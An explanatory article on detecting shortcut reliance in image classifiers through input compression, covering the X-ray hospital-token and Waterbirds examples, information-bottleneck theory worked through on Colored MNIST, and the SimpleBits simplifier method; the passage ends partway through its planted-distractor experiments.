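# Detecting shortcut reliance in image classifiers through input compression

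## Shortcuts, distractors and the idea of compressing the input

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its answers match the labels on a collection of pictures. Many different rules can produce that match, and some have little to do with what the makers wanted. One way to find out which rule a network has learned is input compression, which reduces each picture to as little information as possible while the network can still do its task, so that people can examine what remains.

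Chest X-rays provide a well-documented example of a network learning the wrong rule. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Because of this gap, a model that ranked patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 (AUC is the chance that a random sick patient ranks above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing). A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone, about the same as a network trained only there, and 0.733 within the NIH alone, slightly less than a network trained only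 there. Its higher score on the two hospitals' combined images therefore probably came from its ability to tell the hospitals apart.

Zech and colleagues then tested that suspicion by picking sets of patients that differed only in the hospitals' pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on the hospitals it was trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

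A network could tell the hospitals apart by the small metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the image, because its look and position vary by site. Zech and colleagues saw this cue in the heat maps of a network they had trained to identify the hospital, and that network was right on 99.95% of the NIH images. People who retell the study tend to say that the pneumonia network, which was trained separately, used the token. That is a reasonable inference, but the heat maps came from the hospital network.

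The field's standard example is a classifier that recognises a cow by the grass. It goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which ran three photographs through a commercial tagging service. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but for cows by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels. These photographs only illustrate the concern; the paper's measurements come from wildlife cameras, each fixed in one spot. A network misclassified 19.06% of animal images from locations it had trained on and 41.04% from new locations in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal roughly halved both figures, but the error still more than doubled at new locations, so the scenery outside the crop cannot be the only cause.

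### Core features, shortcuts and distractors

A *core feature* is a feature that the task's designers intend the label to depend on, such as the shape of a cow or a cloudy patch on a lung. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data, but that the designers did not intend the label to depend on. The term *spurious feature* is also common in the literature and means the same thing. A *distractor* is image content that does not help predict the label.

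Whether a feature is a distractor or a shortcut depends on the dataset, so it cannot be determined from a single image. In *When Less Is More*, Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022) built images that put a handwritten digit next to a small picture of a garment, with the digit as the label. If garments are paired with digits at random, seeing a boot does not change the odds of any digit, and the boot is a distractor. Now suppose the dataset is rebuilt so that 95% of sevens appear beside a boot, and every other digit is paired with its own garment at the same rate. An image of a seven beside a boot is the same as before, but a rule that uses only the garment now scores 95%, so the boot has become a shortcut.

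Attempts to put this into mathematics run into a snag. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper about choosing algorithms rather than labelling images, splits an input into two parts and calls the second part spurious if

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment,}$$

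where $y$ is the target and $\perp$ stands for statistical independence. In words, the spurious part adds something to the core part during training and adds nothing afterwards. That is neat but too narrow for most image tasks. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) takes as its standard case one in which the core features determine the training label perfectly and the spurious ones do so imperfectly. Once the core feature fixes the label, nothing else can add information about it. The boot beside a legible seven would then fail the first condition and not count as spurious, although a network might well use it. The looser definition is the safer one for images: a shortcut has to predict the label, whether or not it adds anything to the core feature.

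### Why ordinary test accuracy misses shortcuts

Researchers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a randomly held-out part of the labelled data. Because the split is random, the test data contains the same correlations as the training data, including shortcuts such as cows standing on grass.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) builds its account around this point and is the source of much of the later vocabulary. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can classify these images: use shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or use location. The network, which had three fully connected layers, used location. It did very well on a random test set but did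 no better than guessing once the objects appeared elsewhere.

Geirhos and colleagues derived a nested classification of decision rules based on where the rules fail. Some rules rely on uninformative features and fail even on the training images. Overfitted rules work on the training images but fail on new images of the same kind. Shortcut rules work on both and fail only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. A random test set can therefore reveal overfitting but not shortcuts. They concluded that performance on a dataset is poor evidence for the ability the dataset is supposed to measure.

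Images from a different source are a better test for shortcut reliance than held-out images from the training source. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that classifiers with high scores on held-out X-rays from their own data source lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another hospital system. The same drop occurred with data from a single region, which the researchers had expected to be cleaner.

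*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) summarises a plausible explanation for why networks learn shortcuts even when a core feature is available. Training changes a network in proportion to its remaining error. Once a shortcut classifies most examples confidently, the error on them is close to zero, so they do little to make the network learn the core feature. The network then memorises the few exceptions.

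*Worst-group accuracy* is the standard measure of how much shortcuts harm a classifier. It is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group of test images, with one group for each combination of label and shortcut. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the dataset now used in most of this work. Its images are birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the training waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. On a set of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

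The average accuracy is high because it gives little weight to the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the test set to have enough rare cases to measure, then weighted each group by its share of the skewed training data. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a classifier that got every such bird wrong would lose little more than one percentage point. The same network was 100% accurate on every group in training, which is consistent with memorisation.

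The measure requires someone to already know the shortcut and label the images for it. It also depends on which images make up the minority group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one rival training method, slightly ahead on the original data, dropped by about 34.7% when the composition of the minority group changed.

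### Two meanings of "what the task needs"

Describing compression as keeping what the task needs and discarding the rest is ambiguous. What the task needs can mean whatever is enough to score well on the dataset, which in the cow task may be the grass alone. It can also mean what the makers of the task had in mind, which doesn't include the grass. An algorithm given only images and labels can optimise for the first meaning but not the second, because the data doesn't contain the makers' intention.

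Researchers also disagree about what the intention is. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examines why 287 papers called a correlation spurious. In 126 the reason was that it fails to generalise, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it (a paper could give several reasons). Only 12 used the textbook meaning, a correlation without causation. One example is a photograph of a person holding up a fish, labelled "tench" in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. The person counts as irrelevant largely because the list of labels has no entry for "person" or "angler".

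A feature can be a shortcut even if it still predicts the label on new data. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Tubes show up clearly on X-rays, and a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the lung. Because that correlation comes from ordinary medical practice, it may hold in many hospitals, and a test on outside data could miss the shortcut. Yet the network would be useless for a newly arrived patient who has no tube. The definition of a shortcut above therefore refers to what the task is meant to rest on, and does not require that the feature fail on new data.

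### Reliance, sufficiency and necessity

A classifier may not use every feature in the data. *Reliance* is the degree to which a classifier's output changes when a feature changes and everything else stays the same. A feature is *sufficient* if the classifier reaches the same answer when only that feature is kept, and *necessary* if removing it changes the answer.

To make this exact one has to say what "removing" means, because a network always expects a complete image. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) fills the gap with random content. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and a set of features $S$, let

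$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right],$$

the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and all the others, $\bar S$, take random ones. The set $S$ is sufficient, up to a tolerance $\epsilon$, if $f_S(x)$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the original output $f(x)$. It is necessary if randomising $S$ and keeping everything else brings the average output to within $\epsilon$ of what the classifier gives for wholly random input. This is stricter than the everyday sense of "necessary", since it demands that the rest of the image leave the classifier with nothing to go on.

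Suppose a network classifies whether an X-ray comes from Mount Sinai using two features that identify the hospital, a token ($a$) and the style of the lettering ($b$). Each feature is 1 if it has the Mount Sinai form and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs 1 if either is present, so $f = \max(a, b)$. For an image with $a = b = 1$, the output stays at 1 if we keep the token and randomise the lettering, so the token is sufficient. The output also stays at 1 if we randomise the token and keep the lettering, so the token is not necessary. The same holds for the lettering. A test that alters one feature at a time would therefore find no reliance on either, even though the network uses only these two features.

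Real images contain this kind of redundancy. When Zech and colleagues divided the X-ray into 49 regions, the network identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty from each of 35.7 regions on average. These regions are cells in the network's last layer, which also take in pixels from outside their own square, so the evidence is less local than the count suggests. Painting over the token would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital.

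### Shrinking the picture

Input compression means making the input as small as possible while the classifier still performs, then inspecting what remains. This can happen during training, so that the network learns from the compressed images, or afterwards with a *post-hoc method*, which is applied to a trained classifier without changing it. The result is often a *simplified image*, optimised to need few bits while keeping the information the classifier uses for its task. Some methods instead compress the network's internal representation of the image, an approach called the information bottleneck.

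Compressing the input should remove distractors, because they take up space and contribute nothing to the answer. Shortcuts are harder to detect, because compression preserves at best a sufficient set of features. When a core feature and a shortcut carry the same information about the label, compression will favour whichever takes fewer bits to encode. If only a patch of green remains from a photo of a cow in a meadow, then green is enough to get the label on this dataset, but the classifier may still use the cow as well. If the cow remains and the grass doesn't, the grass may also have been sufficient but taken more bits to encode.

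Most methods that simplify whole images use a *generative model* to measure how "small" an image is. This is a model of the distribution of images that can assign an image a probability, produce new images, or both. A more probable image needs a shorter code, so it counts as smaller. Pixel count wouldn't work as a measure, because an all-black square can have as many pixels as a street scene.

A normalizing flow is a network that can turn images into random noise and noise back into images. Because the conversion loses no information, the model can compute an image's exact probability. Schirrmeister and colleagues used a flow called Glow to measure the simplicity of images.

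A variational autoencoder has an encoder that condenses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that list. The probability that the model assigns to an image is too hard to compute exactly, so training maximises a lower bound on it, as Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) explain in *Chroma-VAE*.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise that has been added to real images. After training, they can start from pure noise and produce a new image step by step. Exact probabilities are harder to get from a diffusion model than from a flow, but diffusion models are good tools for editing because their images are convincing.

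Editing an image tests reliance more directly than compressing it does. A *counterfactual image* is a version of an image edited as little as possible to change either one feature or the classifier's decision. For example, an edit might replace the meadow behind a cow with a beach. If the label changes, the classifier relied on the meadow, provided that the edit didn't alter the cow.

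## Theory: what compression can and cannot say about relevance

Compressing an image requires a way to count the information in it. The usual unit is *bits per dimension* (bpd). If a generative model gives an image $x$ the probability $p(x)$, the ideal code for that image under the model is $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits long. Dividing by the number of pixel values, $d$, gives

$$\text{bpd}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d}.$$

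A 32 × 32 colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$. Storing these values directly, at 8 bits each, takes 24,576 bits, compared with 9,216 at 3 bpd and 1,536 at 0.5 bpd. Schirrmeister and colleagues minimise the number of bits when they simplify an image, so it matters which properties of an image affect that number.

### Why smooth images get short codes

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) found, in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, that a model trained on photographs of subjects such as frogs and trucks can give shorter codes to other kinds of image. They trained PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts pixel values one after another, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then measured the average code length for several kinds of image, all resized to 32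 × 32. The last column converts their figures into bits per image.

| Images | bpd | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| One flat colour | 0.25 | 768 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.55 | 1,690 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.19 | 3,656 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.21 | 6,789 |
| Random noise | 8.22 | 25,252 |

Images of house numbers get much shorter codes than photographs like those in the model's training data. Encoding noise takes slightly more bits than storing its raw values.

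To check that complexity was responsible, Serrà and colleagues averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The probability the model assigned to the images rose at every step. The researchers also compared the log probabilities from the CIFAR-10 model with the sizes of the images as PNG files, a lossless format, and found a correlation of −0.96. File size therefore predicts most of the variation in that model's log probabilities. The correlation was weaker, −0.77, for models trained on pictures of clothing.

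Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, worked out how this happens in flows. Each layer of a typical flow leaves one part of the values, $x_{\text{id}}$, as it is and transforms the other part:

$$y = \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right) \cdot \exp\left(s(x_{\text{id}})\right).$$

A small network computes $t$ and $s$ from the untouched part. The image's log probability rises with the sum of the $s$ values but falls if $y$ is far from zero. A large $s$ magnifies the term in the bracket, so it raises the log probability only if $t$ cancels $x_{\text{change}}$ almost exactly. The image therefore gets a short code if the network can predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones. With a checkerboard pattern, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and guessing that it resembles them works for any smooth picture.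 A flow that Kirichenko and colleagues had trained on garments predicted the pixels of handwritten digits, which it had never seen, and gave the digits a higher probability than the garments.

The choice of training images makes surprisingly little difference to how a model ranks images by probability. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained separate Glow models on four image collections, including the house numbers. Any two of these models ranked images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96. The team also split images into waves and combined the wave strengths of one image with the wave positions of another. The mixture looks like the image that supplied the positions, but its probability under Glow correlated above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the strengths and below 0.05 with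 that of the other.

This depends partly on the model's design. Standard Glow uses convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels. When the same team replaced them with layers that connect every pixel to every other, models trained on digits and models trained on garments no longer gave high probability to the same images. The redesigned model also distinguished garments from digits much better, although its codes for garments were longer (4.8 bpd against 2.9). However, *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports a strong dependence on image complexity in diffusion models too, so the effect is not limited to flows.

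A method that minimises bpd will therefore tend to remove texture and fine detail first, whatever they depict. The 2020 experiments showed this directly with Glow, which stores an image in three parts, the last of which holds mostly the overall shape of the object. When the team fixed that part and adjusted the other two to make the image as probable as possible, the shape stayed and the detail blurred away. That would be a useful simplification for some tasks. But on a lung image, a fine net-like pattern takes more bits to encode than a patch of fog of the same size, and a doctor may be looking for either.

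### The information bottleneck

Code length alone takes no account of the label. The *information bottleneck* adds it. *The information bottleneck method*, by Tishby and colleagues, introduced the idea in 1999. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the label and $Z$ a representation computed from the image alone. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits that knowing $A$ saves, on average, in describing $B$. The objective is

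$$\max_Z \; I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z),$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the price of each bit kept about the image.

What this does to a single feature follows in one step. Suppose $Z$ already holds some features, and consider adding another one, $F$, that can be read off the image. The objective changes by

$$I(Y;F \mid Z) - \beta\, H(F \mid Z).$$

The first term is the information $F$ adds about the label. The second contains the entropy $H(F \mid Z)$, the average number of bits needed to state $F$ once $Z$ is known. Adding $F$ improves the objective if it provides more than $\beta$ bits about the label for each of those bits.

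A distractor adds no information about the label, so the first term is zero and any positive $\beta$ favours dropping it. However, the penalty for keeping it is proportional to its entropy, so a distractor with very little entropy can stay with almost no penalty. For core features and shortcuts, both terms are positive and the same test applies to each.

### A worked example: Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) devised for *Invariant Risk Minimization*, is simple enough to work through by hand. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how to build it. Handwritten digits from 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and those from 5 to 9 get 1. A random 25% of these labels are then flipped to produce the final labels. Each image is also coloured red or green to match its final label, except that a random fraction of the colours are flipped. This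 fraction is 20% in one training set, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test set, where the colour therefore usually points to the wrong label.

Shape is the core feature here and colour is the shortcut. The version that Yang and colleagues use has a single training set in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. Shape agrees with it 75% of the time. Because the colour copies the final label without regard to the shape, the two are independent once the label is given. Write $C$ for colour, $S$ for the class that the shape indicates, and $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with probability $p$. If both labels are equally common, then

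$$I(Y;C) = 1 - h(0.1) \approx 0.53, \qquad I(Y;S) = 1 - h(0.25) \approx 0.19.$$

To find what they carry together, split the images by whether colour and shape point to the same label. They do so in 70% of images ($0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25$), and then they are right 96.4% of the time. In the other 30%, colour is right three times out of four. This gives

$$I(Y;C,S) = 1 - 0.7\,h(0.036) - 0.3\,h(0.25) \approx 0.60.$$

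Shape therefore adds only 0.07 bits to the information colour already provides. It adds no accuracy, because colour is more likely to be right when the two disagree. The best rule that uses both gives the same answers as colour alone, and is right 90% of the time.

Encoding the colour takes 1 bit. Encoding the shape's class takes a further 0.88 bits, slightly less than 1 because the colour partly predicts it. Each bit spent on shape adds about 0.08 bits of information about the label. If a representation has to keep or drop each feature whole, the bottleneck drops shape once $\beta$ exceeds 0.08 and keeps colour until $\beta$ reaches 0.53. Between these thresholds, compression removes the core feature and keeps the shortcut. The thresholds are only a guide, because a representation that stores features with some noise could keep a trace of shape at higher $\beta$. Compression also removes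 a real distractor, which of the five digits in a class the image shows. Encoding this would take another 2.3 bits and add no information about the label.

Compression can also remove the shortcut. Suppose nobody had flipped the labels, so that shape determined them completely. Shape would then provide 1 bit of information about the label and take 1 bit to store, while colour would still provide only 0.53 bits for the same storage. The bottleneck would keep shape and drop colour for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1. This order can reverse if shape takes more bits to store than colour. If shape takes $a$ bits and colour takes $b$, colour scores higher once $\beta(a-b)$ exceeds 0.47. This is a realistic concern for methods that produce simplified images, because edges take bits to store, and a legible digit has many more of them than a smear of red.

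Labels without noise cause another difficulty, which Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) set out in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*. A representation cannot contain more information about the label than about the image it comes from, so

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z) \le (1-\beta)\, I(Y;Z) \le (1-\beta)\, H(Y).$$

When the image determines the label, setting $Z = Y$ reaches this bound for every $\beta$ from 0 to 1. The ideal compressed representation is then the label itself, so inspecting it would not show whether the network got the label from the shape or the colour, and changing $\beta$ would not help. Most training sets meet this condition because each image occurs once, with one label.

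A bottleneck reveals something about features only if a further restriction prevents it from transmitting only the class label. Requiring $Z$ to be an image is not quite enough. Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that a network trained only to make simplified images easy to classify could turn every image of a class into the same picture. They guard against this by also testing the classifier on the original images.

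### Three notions of simplicity

"Simple" can mean that a feature takes few bits, that a network learns it easily, or that a person can describe it easily. Arguments about compression often switch between these meanings. Yang and colleagues, for instance, say that networks prefer shortcuts because shortcuts are the most efficient code that predicts the label. This connects taking few bits with being easy to learn, which describes Colored MNIST well but doesn't hold everywhere.

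A flat coloured band across the top of every image, in a random colour unrelated to the label, is a distractor. If it covers eight of the 32 rows, it contains 768 values. At the 0.25 bpd that Serrà and colleagues measured for flat colour, it takes about 192 bits, less than 3% of the bits in an average CIFAR-10 photograph. Removing the band saves so little that a compression method may well leave it in, so its survival is weak evidence that the classifier uses it. If the band had the same colour in every image, its entropy would be zero, and removing it would not improve the information bottleneck objective at all.

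Detailed backgrounds cause the opposite error. Yang and colleagues mention Waterbirds, whose backgrounds can contain a lot of information. A person can describe such a background in one word ("water"), and networks learn it readily, as the low worst-group accuracy after ordinary training suggests. But ripples and reeds take many bits to encode, so compression may delete a background that the classifier relies on, or reduce it to a blue tint if the classifier responds to the tint.

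How easily a network learns a feature depends on its architecture as well as on the data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) treats Colored MNIST as a problem about two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and then swaps their roles. The two-bit problem is the same after the swap, but a network must still infer shape from many pixels, while it can read colour from any inked pixel. The training method under study failed more visibly on the swapped version.

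An image with a short description in words can also have a long code. "Random static" is only two words, yet static had the longest codes of any image Serrà and colleagues tested. Relevance to a classifier can differ from both measures. If one fixed pattern of static were added very faintly to every image of one class, a network could probably learn to detect it with a single filter. The pattern's presence is one bit in the bottleneck's terms, but a generative model would need many bits to encode the pattern, and a person looking at the pictures would not see it.

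### Why the data alone cannot settle the question

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no algorithm can tell the core feature from the shortcut using the training data alone, without further assumptions. They distinguish invariant features, which they define as the direct causes of the label, from spurious ones. This differs from the distinction between features that the makers of a task intend and those they don't, but the two coincide in Colored MNIST because its recipe derives the label from the shape.

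Their proof starts from an example with two ways of producing a dataset. In the first, someone picks a shape at random and gives it a label that matches the shape 75% of the time. They then pick a colour that matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second, someone picks a colour at random and gives it a label that matches the colour 85% of the time. They then pick a shape that matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 70% in the other.

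When their halves are pooled, the two datasets have identical statistics. In both, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, independently given the label. Every combination of shape, colour and label therefore has the same probability in both datasets, and an algorithm that sees only the pooled data has no basis for treating them differently. The bottleneck calculation gives 0.39 bits for colour and 0.19 for shape in each case, and strong compression keeps the colour. But shape causes the label in the first dataset and colour causes it in the second, so compression keeps the right feature only in the second.

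Lin and colleagues built both datasets. The first is ordinary Colored MNIST, and they call the second MCOLOR. In each test set, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Told which half each image came from? | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
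| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failures gives extra weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong, while EIIL uses a first, biased network to guess how the data should be divided. Both were designed to avoid shortcuts, but each does badly on one of the datasets because it builds in an assumption about what a shortcut looks like. EIIL, for example, gets 67.2% on Colored MNIST but 17.8% on MCOLOR. Yang and colleagues' Chroma-VAE gets about 72% on reversed Colored MNIST without being told which half each example belongs to. It assumes that the shortcut is the feature that takes fewer bits to encode, which on MCOLOR would presumably lead it to discard the colour.

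The general theorem covers any distribution of images and labels in which the spurious features are related to the label. Exactly the same distribution can be generated in another way, in which some of those features count as invariant. Lin and colleagues conclude that methods that work without extra information succeed because of assumptions, and that researchers should state those assumptions openly.

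### What extra information can do

Keeping the sources of the data apart is one remedy. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both places, but it varies, and the variation gives it away as spurious. Their method looks for a representation $\Phi$ that has the same relation to the label in every environment:

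$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = z] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = z] \quad \text{for all environments } e, e'.$$

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label with 80% reliability in one training set and 90% in the other, while shape predicts it with 75% reliability in both, so only shape meets the condition. Researchers often destroy the information about where each example came from by shuffling their data, which Arjovsky and colleagues point out is not something nature does. The original NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes.

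Separate environments help only with shortcuts that vary between them, so they may not expose chest tubes as a shortcut in X-rays of collapsed lungs. In practice, invariant risk minimization also replaces its exact condition with a penalty that is easier to compute, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that training with this penalty can fail even when the environments are given.

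When nobody has recorded the environments, other facts about each image, such as when and where it was taken, may serve instead. Lin and colleagues use such facts to divide the data and show that two conditions are needed. Once the invariant features are known, the extra facts must give no further information about the label. And for every spurious feature, some division of the data by those facts must change the feature's relation to the label. An algorithm cannot replace these facts with a division computed from the images and labels themselves, because that breaks the first condition.

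Both conditions matter in practice. In one test, networks learned to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training. It was no better when the method could use one other attribute, such as whether the person looked young, but it rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. In another test, networks learned to classify land cover outside Africa and were then tested on data from Africa. Using location raised accuracy from 58.3% to 66.1%, but using climate data raised it only to 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to climate itself helping to predict what grows in a place, which violates the first condition.

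The same problem would probably arise with the hospitals in Zech and colleagues' X-ray study. Their pneumonia rates differed so much that knowing the hospital still changes the odds of pneumonia, unless the lung findings fully determine the diagnosis.

People can also say in advance which transformations of an image, such as small rotations or changes in brightness, should not change the answer. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich et al., 2021) bases a theory of compression on such transformations. Two images count as equivalent if one of the transformations turns one into the other. A *maximal invariant* $M(X)$ is a function that has the same value for equivalent images and different values for all others. It discards everything the transformations can change and keeps the rest.

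The main theorem gives the smallest number of bits, on average, that a code needs if it is to serve every task with these invariances, while losing at most $\delta$ bits of predictive performance on any of them:

$$\text{Rate}(\delta) = H[M(X)] - \delta = H[X] - H[X \mid M(X)] - \delta.$$

For $\delta$ larger than $H[M(X)]$, the rate is zero. The term $H[X \mid M(X)]$ is the reduction in rate due to the invariances, and it can be very large. A record of 1,000 coin tosses takes 1,000 bits. If the order of the tosses doesn't matter, the number of heads is a maximal invariant, and it takes about 6 bits. For a rotated and shifted digit, an ordinary neural compressor used 130 bits and the invariant one used 48. On ImageNet, Dubois and colleagues report compression more than a thousand times greater than JPEG's, with no loss in classification.

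With a single known task, this approach reduces to compressing the predicted label, which is essentially the information bottleneck. With a list of invariances instead, the code has to keep whatever any permitted task might need, so it cannot drop shape from Colored MNIST merely because colour predicts the label better. The code drops colour and keeps shape if the list includes swapping red and green, but keeps both if the list includes only rotations and shifts. Someone therefore has to think of colour as a possible shortcut before this approach can remove it, and a hospital's token that nobody has noticed would remain in the code.

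The remaining source of information is a person who knows what the task is for. If compression reduces a Colored MNIST image to a red smear, anyone who knows that the task is to read digits can tell that something has gone wrong, whereas on MCOLOR the same smear would be what the task requires. This judgement needs no environments or predefined list of transformations, but it does need a feature that people can see and recognise, and they would miss the faint static pattern.

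## Experiments with planted distractors: simplifying images during training

In theory, distractors should be easy for compression to remove, because any penalty on bits favours dropping them. Schirrmeister and colleagues tested this by planting distractors in images. Their method, SimpleBits, trains a second network, the simplifier, alongside the classifier. The simplifier rewrites every training image in as few bits as it can while still letting the classifier learn the task. People can then look at the rewritten images to see what remains. They know in advance that a planted distractor should disappear, but nobody knows for certain what should disappear from an ordinary photograph.

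### How SimpleBits rewrites an image

SimpleBits uses three networks. A Glow model $G$, pretrained on a large general collection of small photographs, measures code length. A simplifier takes an image and outputs another of the same size, and a classifier $f$ is trained alongside the simplifier.

Each round starts with a batch of images $X_{\text{orig}}$ and their labels $y$. The simplifier rewrites the batch, and the classifier takes one training step on the result:

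$$X_{\text{sim}} = \text{simplifier}(X_{\text{orig}}), \qquad f' = \text{train\_step}\left(f,\; l(f(X_{\text{sim}}), y)\right).$$

Here $l$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and $f'$ is the classifier after the step. The training procedure then adjusts the simplifier to reduce

$$L = \lambda_{\text{sim}}\left(-\log p_G(X_{\text{sim}})\right) + 10\, l(f'(X_{\text{orig}}), y) + l(f(X_{\text{sim}}), y) + l(f'(X_{\text{sim}}), y).$$

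The first term is the code length of the rewritten images, and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ sets the penalty per bit. The second is the updated classifier's loss on the original images. The last two measure how well the classifier performs on the rewritten images before and after its update. Schirrmeister and colleagues added them because they made training more stable.

The second term looks odd at first, because the simplifier never touches the original images. It can influence that loss only through the classifier's training step. For a plain gradient step of size $\eta$, with $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters, a first-order approximation gives

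$$l(f'(X_{\text{orig}}), y) \approx l(f(X_{\text{orig}}), y) - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, l(f(X_{\text{orig}}), y) \cdot \nabla_\theta\, l(f(X_{\text{sim}}), y).$$

The simplifier can reduce the left side only by making the last product larger, so training on the rewritten images must move the classifier's parameters in the same direction as training on the originals would. Since $\eta$ is small, this signal is weak, which is one reason for the factor of ten. The formula is only a guide, because SimpleBits uses a more elaborate optimiser.

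The second term also discourages a collapse in which every image of a class becomes the same picture. The simplifier receives the full original image, so it could infer the class and paint every seven one flat shade of grey and every three another. Flat shades take very few bits, and the classifier would soon sort them without error. But a training step on grey squares does little for accuracy on real sevens, so the loss on the originals would stay high. The collapse is still possible, and the last two terms still favour images whose class is obvious.

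Two details of SimpleBits affect how to interpret its simplified images. The simplifier adds its output to the original image, so anything that training does not push it to change stays as it was. SimpleBits also switches off the penalty on bits for any image on which the updated classifier's loss exceeds 0.1, which means the correct label has a probability below about 90%. It therefore compresses hard-to-classify images less. In a dataset like Waterbirds, the penalty would probably be off for longer on the few waterbirds over land than on the typical ones, and a viewer who looks only at typical outputs could miss the difference.

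The classifier has no normalisation layers, which many image networks use to rescale their inputs. With such layers, the simplifier could save bits by dimming an image, and the classifier would brighten it again. Schirrmeister and colleagues used a small network that reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, because it ran faster than a larger one that reached 94.0%.

### Four datasets with a known distractor

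The planted-distractor experiments combine three familiar image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), garments (Fashion-MNIST) and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Label | Distractor | What stayed visible |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | A garment beside the digit | The digit |
| Digit | Uniform random noise over the digit | The digit |
| Digit | A CIFAR-10 photograph blended with the digit | The digit and slight traces of the photograph's colours |
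| Direction of stripes | The CIFAR-10 photograph under the stripes | Only the tips of the vertical stripes |

In the first dataset, the garment appears on the left or the right at random, so the simplifier can't learn to blank out a fixed half of the picture. It has to recognise which half holds the garment.

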